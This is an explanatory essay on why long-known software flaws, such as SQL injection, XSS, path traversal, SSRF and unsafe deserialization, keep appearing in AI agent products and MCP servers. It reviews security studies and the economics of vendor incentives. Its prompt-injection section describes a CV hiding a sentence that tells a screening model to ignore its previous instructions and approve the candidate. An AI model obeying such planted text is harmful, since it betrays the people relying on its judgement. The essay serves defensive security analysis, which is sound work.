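# Why long-understood security flaws keep shipping in new AI agent products

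## The old flaws and the new products

An agent product is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, opening a file, sending an email or running a command, and triggers them through tools. It includes the model and the ordinary code around it, which passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. That code can have ordinary security bugs, and many of the flaws researchers report in agent products are of kinds programmers have known since the 1990s or earlier.

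A flaw class is a family of security bugs with the same underlying cause. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory-safety bugs are among the flaw classes with the longest records. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces SQL injection, cross-site scripting and the exploitation of buffer overflows (one kind of memory-safety bug) to one recurring problem, which is that systems mishandle the difference between data and instructions. An injection flaw lets input meant as data run as an instruction.

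### SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. Suppose a website looks up a balance by customer name. The quickest way to write the lookup is to join pieces of text, as in this adaptation of an example from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security:

```
query = "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
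database.run(query)
```

This works for a customer called Smith but breaks for one called O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the quoted value early and the database parses the rest of the name as SQL. O'Brien only gets an error message, but someone who puts valid SQL after the apostrophe can get it to run with whatever rights the website has on the database. The query arrives as one string, with nothing to mark which characters came from the developer and which from the visitor, so the database can't treat them differently.

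The same query with a parameter looks like this:

```
query = "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?"
database.run(query, name)
```

This is a parameterised query. The developer writes the SQL first, with a question mark in place of the value, and the program sends the value separately. The database then looks for a customer whose name is exactly the string the visitor typed. Security engineers would call this a structural fix, meaning a change to a language, interface or architecture that makes a flaw class impossible or very hard to write. The fix is incomplete because table names, column names and sort order cannot be parameters. For those, OWASP advises developers to match the visitor's choice against a fixed list. It strongly discourages escaping, an older approach that alters special characters in the input so that they lose their effect, because the details differ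 between databases and escaping may not stop every attack.

SQL injection and its remedy were both in print by the end of 1998. On 25 December, issue 54 of the hacker magazine *Phrack* published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998), which described how visitors could "piggyback" commands onto a website's queries to Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies the writer as Jeff Forristal and the article as the first public discussion of the flaw. The article does not use the phrase "SQL injection". After some advice on quotation marks, it recommends as "best of all" that developers keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the visitor's input to the database as parameters. One of the two page formats that Forristal examined already escaped quotation marks automatically, but it was still vulnerable because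 the escaping did not protect every kind of field. A colleague had reported the matter to Microsoft beforehand, and by Forristal's account the company answered that it was not a problem.

### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the equivalent mistake in a web page. A page mixes text with markup, and the browser interprets the markup, including any scripts. Suppose a site shows readers' comments under an article and copies them into the page unchanged. If a comment contains a script, each later reader's browser runs it as though it came from the site. The script can read what the reader types into the site's forms and send it elsewhere.

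The remedy is output escaping. When the site writes the comment into the page, it replaces characters that have a meaning in markup with codes that only display them, so `<` becomes `&lt;`. The reader still sees an angle bracket, but the browser doesn't read it as the start of a tag. Escaping is harder to get right by hand than a parameterised query, because the correct replacement depends on whether the text goes in a paragraph, a link address, or a script.

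The first description of XSS is harder to date than that of SQL injection. The usual landmark is *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000), published on 2 February by the CERT Coordination Center, a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000), published the same day, described a "new class" of attack that affected every web server and browser on the market. CERT noted that discussion sites had long guarded against users who planted scripts in messages to other users. But many sites had overlooked another route, in which a visitor clicks a link prepared by someone else and unknowingly sends a script to the site, which inserts it straight into the page it returns. CERT had no reports of anyone exploiting this yet. It told web developers that they had to fix the problem, since nothing users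 could do would fully solve it.

The name "cross-site scripting" (XSS) dates from the same weeks. A small group of Microsoft engineers chose it on 17 January 2000, after research that began in mid-December 1999, according to the company's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). The post ends with the hope that in another ten years they would be celebrating the flaw's death. The Microsoft Security Response Center (2025) reported that it had mitigated more than 970 XSS cases since January 2024, ranging from low impact to critical severity.

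### Memory-safety bugs

In languages such as C and C++, the programmer decides how much memory each piece of data gets and when to free it, and the language mostly does not check. A buffer overflow occurs when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, such as 64 bytes for a name, and copies in a longer input without checking its length. The extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory, which often includes the address at which the program will resume when the current function ends. An attacker who changes that address can choose what the program does next. In *Buffer Overflows*, Cowan, Wagle and colleagues describe the goal as control of a privileged program and, if it has enough privileges, of the whole machine.

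A use-after-free is a mistake about timing. An example in MITRE's *CWE-416* goes like this: an error occurs, the program frees a block of memory, and a later line passes the old address to the error log. By then the program may have given the same block to another piece of code. The old address now leads to someone else's data, and if an attacker has influenced that data, the result can be a leak, a crash or remote code execution, which is an attacker's ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. (MITRE is a US non-profit. Its Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a public catalogue that gives each type of weakness a number.)

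The standard remedy for both bugs is a memory-safe language, which checks each access against the size of the buffer and prevents a program from using memory it has already freed. To prevent use-after-free, MITRE first recommends choosing a language with automatic memory management. It rates clearing a pointer after freeing it as only an extra layer of defense.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) dates the understanding of buffer overflows to 1972 at the latest, based on a passage in a computer security study by James P. Anderson. BRG's *Nervous System* likewise credits a US Air Force planning study of October 1972 with the first printed outline of the threat. In the passage the blog quotes, an operating system moves data without properly checking the source and destination addresses, which lets a user overwrite part of the system with their own code and seize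 control. This only loosely matches the textbook overflow, because it concerns unchecked addresses more than over-long input, but an unchecked copy causes both. Flaws in the same family still appear more than fifty years later. GCVE's *CWE-416*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 12,489 vulnerabilities under use-after-free alone, including one in Acrobat Reader from September 2026.

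### Five more flaw classes

Several other classes of flaw appear repeatedly in agent products. Forristal's 1998 article describes early cases of three of them, all in commercial web software.

Command injection works like SQL injection, but it targets the operating system instead of a database. A program inserts input into a command line and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Special characters in the input can then end the intended command and start another. MITRE's *CWE-78* recommends using a library call instead of an external program where possible, and otherwise a function that takes each argument separately. Code injection is the same mistake with a programming-language interpreter, and the safest way to prevent it is never to run input as code.

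Path traversal occurs when a program builds a file path from input and that input leads outside the folder the developer intended. The fix is to work out the final path first and reject it if it falls outside the permitted folder. A demonstration site that shipped with Microsoft's IIS 4.0 web server had this flaw in 1998.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), a server fetches a web address that someone else supplied without checking where it leads. This is dangerous because the server can often reach internal systems that an outsider cannot. In Forristal's version, an example page in the Cold Fusion web software fetched addresses on request, so an outsider could use it to reach an administration page that accepted only local connections. MITRE's *CWE-918* recommends an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted destinations. For products that must be able to connect anywhere, it suggests a list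 of forbidden internal addresses instead, which it rates only moderately effective. Agents that browse the open web are in this second group.

Programs save complex data as a stream of bytes and later rebuild it, a step called deserialization. This is unsafe when the bytes come from an untrusted source and the format, such as Python's pickle, can run code during the rebuilding. The remedy is to use a format that can hold only data, such as JSON, or to refuse to load anything from an untrusted source.

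Missing authentication means that a function that should require a login doesn't. Authorization is a separate check on what a user may do once logged in. The usual fix for missing authentication is to require a login everywhere by default and make each exception explicit. In 1998, an upgrade from IIS 3.0 to 4.0 left old administration pages in place but replaced the component that had asked for the password. Only one of those pages still worked, and it let anyone see the directories on the server's drives.

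### Advisories and CVE numbers

Much of the public evidence about these flaws comes from advisories, which are published notices of a security flaw in a product or group of products. CERT's notice on XSS, an early example, has the usual contents: the systems affected, a description of the flaw, its possible impact, the remedies, and information from vendors. Many advisories carry a CVE number, a public identifier for one flaw in one product. Types of flaw have separate CWE numbers. CVE-2026-33626, for example, is an SSRF flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models. MITRE's SSRF entry records that attackers exploited it in April 2026 to scan for open network ports.

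According to Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), CVE numbers are given to flaws in product implementations and protocols, but not to categories of flaw, single installations or configuration errors. Ten thousand servers running the same faulty version therefore share one number, while a server exposed to the internet by a bad setting may have none. A count of CVEs measures how many distinct product flaws people have found and reported. It is a poor guide to how many people were at risk, and it probably understates problems caused by settings.

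### What happens inside an agent product

An agent product usually has most of the following parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The agent framework, a code library such as LangChain or CrewAI, assembles the text sent to the model and interprets its output. Tools are functions that the framework can call for the model. Stored memory holds notes from earlier sessions. A gateway receives users' messages over the network and passes them on. MCP servers are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced. A company other than the product's maker may well have written these servers.

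An employee might ask a shop's support agent to find out why order 1182 is late and write to the customer. The gateway that receives the message should check who sent it. If it doesn't, the product has a missing-authentication flaw before the model has done anything. The framework then combines the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, any relevant notes from memory and the employee's message into a prompt, which it sends to the model as one sequence of text. The prompt may already contain untrusted text, since the notes could derive from an earlier conversation with a stranger and the tool descriptions could come from somebody else's MCP server.

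The model replies with a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as an order lookup for number 1182. The framework, not the model, then calls the function, and this is the first point where ordinary code acts on the model's output. If the function joins the order number into an SQL string, it has the 1998 SQL injection flaw, whether or not the value passed through a language model. A parameterised query would protect it just as well as it protects a web form.

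The framework adds the returned order record to the prompt, including a delivery note that the customer wrote, which is more untrusted text. The model then generates a request for the courier's tracking page. Ordinary code fetches that address, which could allow SSRF, and returns a page whose contents the shop does not control. If the customer attached a photograph, a tool may save it under the customer's filename, which could allow path traversal. Eventually the model drafts the email, and the framework sends it, writes a summary to memory and displays the result in the employee's browser. Displaying it without output escaping could allow XSS. The summary may carry the customer's or the courier's words into next week's session.

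Untrusted text can enter through the user's message, tool descriptions, tool results and memory, and ordinary code acts on the model's output at every tool call, memory write and display. MITRE's entry on prompting, as reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, advises developers to treat any external source that may contain untrusted data, such as Wikipedia, as potentially malicious. MITRE also says that a generative model's output can't be trusted, and advises running the model without special privileges.

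MITRE's entry on command injection distinguishes programs that run one fixed command with outside input as an argument from programs that accept a whole command and pass it to the operating system. It treats the second kind as a mistake by a programmer who did not expect an untrusted party to reach that input. A coding agent with a shell tool works this way on purpose. Passing arguments separately does not help when the model is meant to choose the command, so the developer has to limit what the commands can reach.

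### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score each candidate's CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes text that it later processes. In the support agent above, such a sentence could appear in the customer's delivery note or on the courier's web page. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but there is no defence equivalent to the parameterised query, because current models take in instructions and data as a single stream and enforce no boundary between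 them.

Prompt injection can also trigger one of the older flaws. MITRE's SSRF entry cites a framework for integrating language models in which an injected prompt could make the service fetch an arbitrary address. The flaw was in ordinary code, which did not check where requests could go.

### The question

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, lists seventeen weaknesses. Four are specific to AI, including prompt injection. The other thirteen are general software weaknesses, including path traversal, command injection, XSS, unsafe deserialization and SSRF. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. The list doesn't include frequencies, so it can't be used to estimate what share of AI vulnerabilities come from these older flaws. It also omits SQL injection and memory-safety bugs.

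Some delay in adopting the remedies for old flaws would not be unusual. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, some twelve years after Forristal recommended parameters in *Phrack*, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. But the parameterised query already existed when developers began building agent products.

There are four main explanations, and they can all be partly true. The economic explanation is that vendors gain by shipping early and bear too little of the cost when a flaw harms their customers. The second is unsafe defaults. Some settings and interfaces are insecure unless the developer or user changes them, so a team that uses them as supplied reproduces the flaw. The third is that developers do not recognise an old flaw in a new setting, perhaps because a model's output does not look to them like untrusted input. The fourth is that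 prompt injection has no structural fix, so any product that lets a model read untrusted text and then act has a weakness that careful programming can limit but not remove.

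## What has been found in agent products

Most of the evidence about flaws in agent products comes from MCP servers. Thousands of developers have published their servers on GitHub, where researchers can read the code and run it. Agent frameworks are mostly open source too, and several teams have audited them. This research largely omits products that companies build for their own use, because outsiders can't see the code.

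### TrendAI's sweep of MCP servers

*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a search of 19,077 repositories, each holding the code of one MCP server project. Both researchers work at TrendAI, a Trend Micro business that sells security products. They used an AI agent running on Google's Gemini for the first pass, and it flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. When they read some of the reports, they found that the agent was flagging every potential problem, despite instructions not to. They then had the same model reassess its findings and discard hallucinations and unproven cases, which left just over 15,000.

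They drew 2,287 of these at random and passed them to a second agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The agent kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser reviewed those themselves and judged 93 to be exploitable, which is 21% of those the agent kept and 4.1% of the sample.

More than half of the 438 findings failed because the agent had ignored the surrounding code. In some cases it reported an SQL injection that would let an attacker write to a database that the server already let its users write to. In others the server only took input from a program on the same machine, so an attacker who could reach it would already have more serious access. The two researchers admit that some of the findings they rejected on these grounds could still be exploitable, for instance if an attacker took over the connection between the server's user and the language model.

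Most of the 93 confirmed flaws are of familiar kinds. SQL injection made up 26%, remote code execution 22.5% and path traversal 19%. The remote code execution flaws often came from command injection in servers that wrap a well-known command-line program. Another 7.5% were authentication checks that an attacker could bypass.

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities, with a central figure of about 770. They get the central figure by multiplying the share of flagged findings that proved real (4.1%) by the number of repositories (19,000), when they should have multiplied it by the number of findings (about 15,000). That would give about 610 exploitable flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, and at that ratio 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories, or a little over 2% of the total. Even 450 is probably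 too high for the flaws the agents found, because a full count would turn up more flaws that share a repository.

The agents surely missed some flaws. Nobody reviewed the 1,849 findings that the Claude agent rejected, though the top of the published range allows for real flaws among them. Nobody measured how many flaws the first Gemini pass missed. So the sweep gives only a rough idea of how many servers are vulnerable. It is better evidence about false positives, because the researchers could confirm about one in 25 of the findings that had passed Gemini's own review.

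### Why a risky function is not a flaw

*Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) gives much larger percentages. Kennedy writes for Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, and takes the numbers from the company's 2025 report on software dependencies. Among 2,614 MCP implementations, 82% used file operations prone to path traversal, 67% used functions related to code injection and 34% used functions related to command injection. The shares were 7% for XSS and 6% for SQL injection.

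These are counts of programs that call a certain kind of function. A server that reads files has to call a function that opens files, and the call is harmless if the path is fixed in the code or the program has already checked that the path leads to a permitted folder. The flaw exists only when outside input can reach the call without an adequate check and lets the person supplying it do something they should not be able to do.

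Two of Kennedy's own cases show the difference. Anthropic published a Git server as a model for other developers. A setting was supposed to restrict it to one repository, but some of its tools never checked the path they received against that setting. The server had to open files to do its job, so the flaw was the missing check. A popular server for the design program Figma fetched web pages by inserting an address into a command and passing it to the shell. Its developers could have avoided the risky function by fetching the page with a library call.

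Risky functions can be far more common than actual flaws. In a study of MCP servers, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (*ToFu*, October 2026) found functions that run commands in 31% of the Python repositories they examined and 33% of the JavaScript ones, close to Endor Labs' 34%. When they tested 273 servers by running them, they confirmed only three command injection flaws. Their tests will have missed some, but they would have had to miss a great many for the total to approach a third of the servers.

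Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP, an analysis program from another team, on the same 273 servers. VIPER-MCP first looks for a route through the code from a tool's input to a risky function, which is a stricter test than Endor Labs' count. It found such routes in 48 servers. An AI agent then tried to exploit them and succeeded in 11. In four of those 11, the exploited tool was meant to run whatever code or commands the caller provides, as a Python interpreter does, and they don't regard that as a violation.

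### The 253 flaws in running servers

Ananto and colleagues found flaws themselves by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checking for misbehaviour, usually a crash. Checking only for crashes would miss a file tool that opens a file outside its folder and then returns normally. So their program, ToFu, chooses tests based on the description that each tool supplies to the model. If an argument is a file path, for example, ToFu tries paths that should be off limits. With Python servers, it can record which files the tool actually opens. With JavaScript servers, it mostly checks whether the tool accepted an input it should have rejected, or returned it unescaped. A language model helps choose the tests and write the first inputs, but it does not decide whether a tool has failed.

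The researchers started with 13,875 records in a public catalogue of MCP projects. They removed duplicates, abandoned projects, projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and some others, leaving 2,222. Many of those were in other programming languages or would not build. In the end, 273 servers could complete at least one tool call.

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in these servers. The researchers reproduced the bugs and read the code to find out what each server was meant to do. They rejected 103 candidates as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates. This left 253 flaws in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested:

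| Type of flaw | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

In reflected output, a tool returns text it received without escaping it. If the product displays that text in a browser as markup, the result is XSS. If the text only goes back to the model, no script runs, but the text could still carry a prompt injection. In log injection, a tool writes unescaped input to its log, which lets an attacker forge entries. These two types make up about two thirds of the 253, and in many products they would do little damage.

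The 64 path traversal flaws are more worrying. The tests gave some idea of what a badly confined tool can do when four servers interfered with the researchers' own machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another terminated terminal sessions that did not belong to it.

Ananto and colleagues treat every argument as something an attacker might control, and leave the question of how the attacker would supply it to a separate analysis. This is a sensible way to test code that takes instructions from a language model, since the model may have read untrusted text. But the 43% is the share of servers with a confirmed weakness, and the share an outsider could attack in practice may be smaller.

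SQL injection, the most common flaw in TrendAI's sweep, does not appear in the table. The most likely reason is that ToFu can only test a server that works on its own. Many servers could not be tested because they needed a login or a connection to another system, and a server that queries a company's database usually needs both.

### Official servers and major frameworks

Researchers have found the same kinds of flaw in software from established organisations, so hobbyists are not responsible for all of them. This would be true even if, as Oliveira and Fiser wondered, there were more MCP servers than people using them.

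Akamai, which sells security and content-delivery services, used an AI-supported tool to examine how roughly 300 official MCP servers connect to the systems behind them. The company reported vulnerabilities in three servers, all of which give agents access to databases.

The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, had a security component that checked users' identities and validated each query. But one tool also accepted a database name, which the code added to the front of the query without checking it. This allowed SQL injection. A database name can't be passed as a query parameter, so the code needed to check it against a fixed list. Apache released a patch about a month after Akamai reported the flaw.

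The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, had no authentication when it accepted connections over the network. It checked only that a query began with the word SELECT, so anyone who could reach the server could read from any table. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, the company that maintains the server, added a login option two weeks after hearing from Akamai, but Akamai says the weak query check remains.

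The third server belongs to Alibaba's database service. Anyone who can connect can use one of its components to search an index that may hold table names and descriptions of how the data is organised. Alibaba decided not to fix this.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. It doesn't report how many of the other 297 or so had flaws, so readers can't tell whether the three are typical or the only flawed ones.

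A flaw in an agent framework can matter more because it may affect many products. On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) and *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) both list unsafe deserialization, SSRF, path traversal and use-after-free among them. Both rely on The Register's report of the talk, and neither describes all eleven.

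Three of the eleven were in LangGraph. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) explains how an attacker could combine two of them, an SQL injection and an unsafe deserialization, to run commands on the server of an application set up in a particular way. The flaw in Microsoft's framework was also unsafe deserialization. One user could plant data in a saved session that would run as code on the server when another user rewound the session. In Google's kit, a development assistant that could write files accepted network requests without a login. According to Callahan, one of the kit's deployment commands published this assistant to the cloud along with the product. Google at first disputed that this was a bug, then made a partial fix and paid a bounty.

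Tal said in the Claroty podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks* that CrewAI used an old library to extract text from PDF files. The library also processed fonts, images and other parts of the file, and just giving an agent a malicious document to read could trigger a flaw in that code. Tal said most of the findings were bugs that developers have known how to deal with for twenty years, and most were simple to fix because the code lacked a check or made a wrong calculation.

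Tal counted 21 findings and 12 CVE numbers, while the press reported eleven. The larger count probably includes work outside the six frameworks, since the audit also covered a Cloudflare product for running code that models write. Check Point presented that research in a separate talk, which Forkast, a news site, lists as "When Agentic Glue Melts". Cloudflare rated two of those findings critical and paid for them but issued no CVE numbers or advisories. Microsoft's and Google's flaws didn't receive CVE numbers either, so a count of CVEs would miss all of these.

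### What counts as a vulnerability

Reported percentages vary widely partly because researchers count different things. Missing authentication is the clearest case. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, reports at least one authentication weakness in 380 of 414 audited servers. Oliveira and Fiser excluded missing authentication from their vulnerability count because most MCP servers are known to lack authentication. If they had included it, their sweep would presumably have found most repositories vulnerable.

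Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an even broader definition in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two online marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates and unusable entries. Using a scanner that searches for suspicious patterns and checks by language models, they classified 26.1% of the skills as having at least one vulnerability. Allowing for measurement error and variation between runs, they estimate that the true figure is between 23% and 30%.

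The program's verdicts matched human judgement reasonably well. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing those verdicts. Of the skills the program called vulnerable, 87% were also labelled vulnerable by the researchers, and the program found 83% of all the skills they had labelled vulnerable.

But Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" to cover deliberately malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely dangerous, because their program can't reliably distinguish them. Their fourteen patterns include hidden instructions to the agent, scripts that send data to outside addresses, requests for excessive permissions, and software dependencies with no fixed version. None of the fourteen is SQL injection, path traversal, command injection or SSRF. The 26.1% figure is useful evidence that the marketplaces were poorly vetted two months after skills appeared in Anthropic's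 Claude Code. It has very little bearing on whether developers are repeating old programming mistakes, and 88.5% of the skills contained no scripts where such mistakes could occur.

The choice of method matters almost as much as the definition. Ananto and colleagues ran several security tools on the same 273 MCP servers and got very different results:

| Method | Servers flagged | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
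| Claude Sonnet 5 reviewing each tool | 119 | 44% |
| ToFu, after manual review | 118 | 43% |
| CodeQL, which searches code for insecure patterns | 95 | 35% |
| VIPER-MCP, routes from input to a risky function | 48 | 18% |
| Cisco's scanner for MCP servers | 46 | 17% |
| VIPER-MCP, exploits its agent carried out | 11 | 4% |

Only ToFu's results were checked by hand. Claude Sonnet 5 and ToFu flagged almost the same number of servers, but had only 71 in common. ToFu couldn't test tools that needed a login, and many of CodeQL's alerts were about problems unrelated to tool input, such as sensitive data in logs. Someone could cite this one experiment to claim that 4% of MCP servers are vulnerable, or that 44% are.

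Public records give far lower numbers still. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, collected from the US government's vulnerability database up to February 2026 and the GitHub pages of 100 MCP projects. TrendAI's sample implies about 610 flaws, more than ten times as many. Part of the difference is that the GitHub search was small, but people probably also don't bother to report flaws in servers that hardly anyone uses.

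### Commercial interests and the missing baseline

TrendAI, Endor Labs, Akamai and Check Point sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about agent products. The other studies have less obvious commercial ties, although one member of Liu's team lists an affiliation with Quantstamp, which audits blockchain software. Academics also have something to gain from reporting a high count.

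Commercial interest doesn't appear to have biased all the numbers in the same direction. TrendAI reported that its agents were wrong most of the time, while ToFu, which came from a university team, reported one of the highest rates. Whether an outsider can verify a finding is a more useful distinction than whether a company published it. Apache and LangChain have patched the flaws that Akamai and Check Point reported to them, which is good evidence that those flaws were real. Endor Labs' percentages are believable as counts of functions but would be misleading if read as counts of flaws.

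A bigger limitation is that none of these studies gives a matched rate for new software that isn't built around agents. Researchers could get one by, for example, running the same tests on MCP servers and on ordinary programs that connect to web services and are of similar age, size and popularity. The closest available comparison is earlier research, cited by Liu and colleagues, that found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of 52,000 extensions for the code editor VS Code. That research used a different definition and method, so comparing its 5.6% with 26.1% would be almost meaningless.

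Old kinds of flaw are well documented in new agent products, including official and widely used ones, but nobody has shown that they are more common there than in other new software. The comparison matters because weak incentives and unsafe defaults could affect any young software, so they could explain many old flaws in agent products even if the rate is ordinary. If developers are making extra mistakes because they trust what a language model passes to their code, agent products should have more of these flaws than comparable software, and we can't determine from these studies whether they do.

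## The case that vendors have too little reason to prevent the flaws

A vendor can know how to prevent SQL injection and still have no good business reason to check its product for it. The economic explanation for old flaws in new products is that other people bear most of the damage and buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one. This can be true even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

### Who pays for a breach

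In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that trouble is likely wherever one party could protect a system but another suffers when it fails. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a transaction, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, and they spent less money on security but used it more effectively.

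The four countries differ in many ways besides their rules on disputed withdrawals, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, it compares similar services under different liability rules, which none of the studies of agent products does.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey, compares insecure computers to air pollution because someone who connects an insecure PC to the internet doesn't bear the full cost, just as someone who burns coal doesn't pay for the smoke. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

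Agent products divide responsibility among several parties. A shop's support agent may use a framework from one company, a model from another and an MCP server from an unrelated developer. If that server inserts an order number directly into an SQL query, its author could fix the flaw in minutes but would probably lose nothing in a breach. The shop and its customers, who may not know the server exists, would lose a great deal.

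Anderson also explains why software companies hurry. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and customers find it expensive to switch. One or two firms tend to dominate markets like this, so an early lead can be worth more than a well-made first version. Anderson sums up the resulting approach as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

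A company building a platform has a further reason to require little security: it needs other developers to write for the platform, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little protection. The same incentive would lead the designers of a new protocol for agent tools to let developers publish a server without setting up a login, and most MCP servers do lack authentication. But many MCP servers only take input from a program on the same machine, where a login would add little, so convenience for developers isn't the only possible reason.

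### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a company has an agent product ready to launch. A thorough review of the code around the model would cost $400,000: $100,000 in engineers' time and $300,000 in sales lost by launching two months later. Without the review, there is a 10% chance of a breach in the first year, which would cost everyone affected a total of $10 million. With the review, the chance is 2%. The review therefore cuts the total expected loss from $1 million to $200,000, a benefit of $800,000 across everyone affected, or twice what the review costs.

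The vendor, however, counts only its own share of that saving. Its share might consist of emergency repairs and customers who leave.

| Vendor's share of breach losses | What the review saves the vendor | What the review costs the vendor | Better choice for the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $160,000 | $400,000 | Launch now |
| 50% | $400,000 | $400,000 | Either |
| 60% | $480,000 | $400,000 | Review first |

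A security review is worth its cost to the vendor when *s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the vendor's share of the losses, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a breach without and with the review, *L* is the total loss, and *C* is the cost of the review, including the delay. A liability law gives the vendor more reason to do the review by raising *s*.

Raising *s* isn't always enough. If a rival is about to launch and the review's two-month delay would cost the vendor $1 million in sales, the review costs $1.1 million in total and saves at most $800,000. The vendor would skip it even if it had to pay for all the damage. Most of the lost sales would go to the rival, so the economy would lose much less than the vendor. Requiring every vendor to do the review would remove most of this problem, because no vendor could gain sales by skipping it. This is an argument for security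 requirements that apply before launch, in addition to liability afterwards.

The example also assumes that the vendor knows how likely a breach is. A company that has never had one may well guess too low.

### Buyers who can't judge quality

Customers could in principle solve the problem by paying more for secure products. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used a model of the used-car market to show why they may not. The cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so a sale at any price between those values would benefit both.

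Only the owner knows *x*. At a price of 1, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than 1 to them, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value a car of that quality at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better cars stop selling, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. No price works, so no cars are sold. If buyers could see the quality of each car, trade would resume.

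Akerlof argued that when buyers judge a whole market by its average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group and not to the seller who provided it. Anderson applied this to security products, and it extends easily to agents. A company choosing between two support agents can't see which one uses parameterised queries, and both vendors will call their product secure. A vendor that did a security review has to charge more or launch later, and gains little from it.

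Akerlof's model of the used-car market fits imperfectly in two ways. His sellers know how good their cars are, whereas a software vendor usually doesn't know how many flaws its product has, although it does know whether it looked for them, which the buyer doesn't. Most MCP servers are also free, so buyers' doubts can't lower the price. Their developers compete for users and attention, and extra features probably attract more of both than a security review that no one can see.

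Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. The closest equivalents for MCP servers are GitHub stars and the "verified" badges that some directories award.

### Whether stars and badges help

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* tests both signals. Between November 2025 and March 2026, its researchers collected the records of 9,695 MCP servers from GitHub and three smaller directories and matched them with the results of TrendAI's earlier sweep. They set aside 3,573 servers whose only problem was missing authentication. This left 4,982 security issues in 2,259 servers, or 23% of all the servers collected. Missing authentication still accounts for 2,054 of these issues because the researchers counted it in servers that also had another problem. The next most common issues were access to arbitrary files (880), denial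 of service (490), command injection (476) and SSRF (422). There were 211 cases of SQL injection.

The average number of issues per server hardly changed with the number of stars or recorded code changes, except that servers with no recorded changes had the highest average. TrendAI thinks these are mostly copies of other projects, which would have inherited the originals' flaws. Verified servers averaged nearly as many issues as unverified ones.

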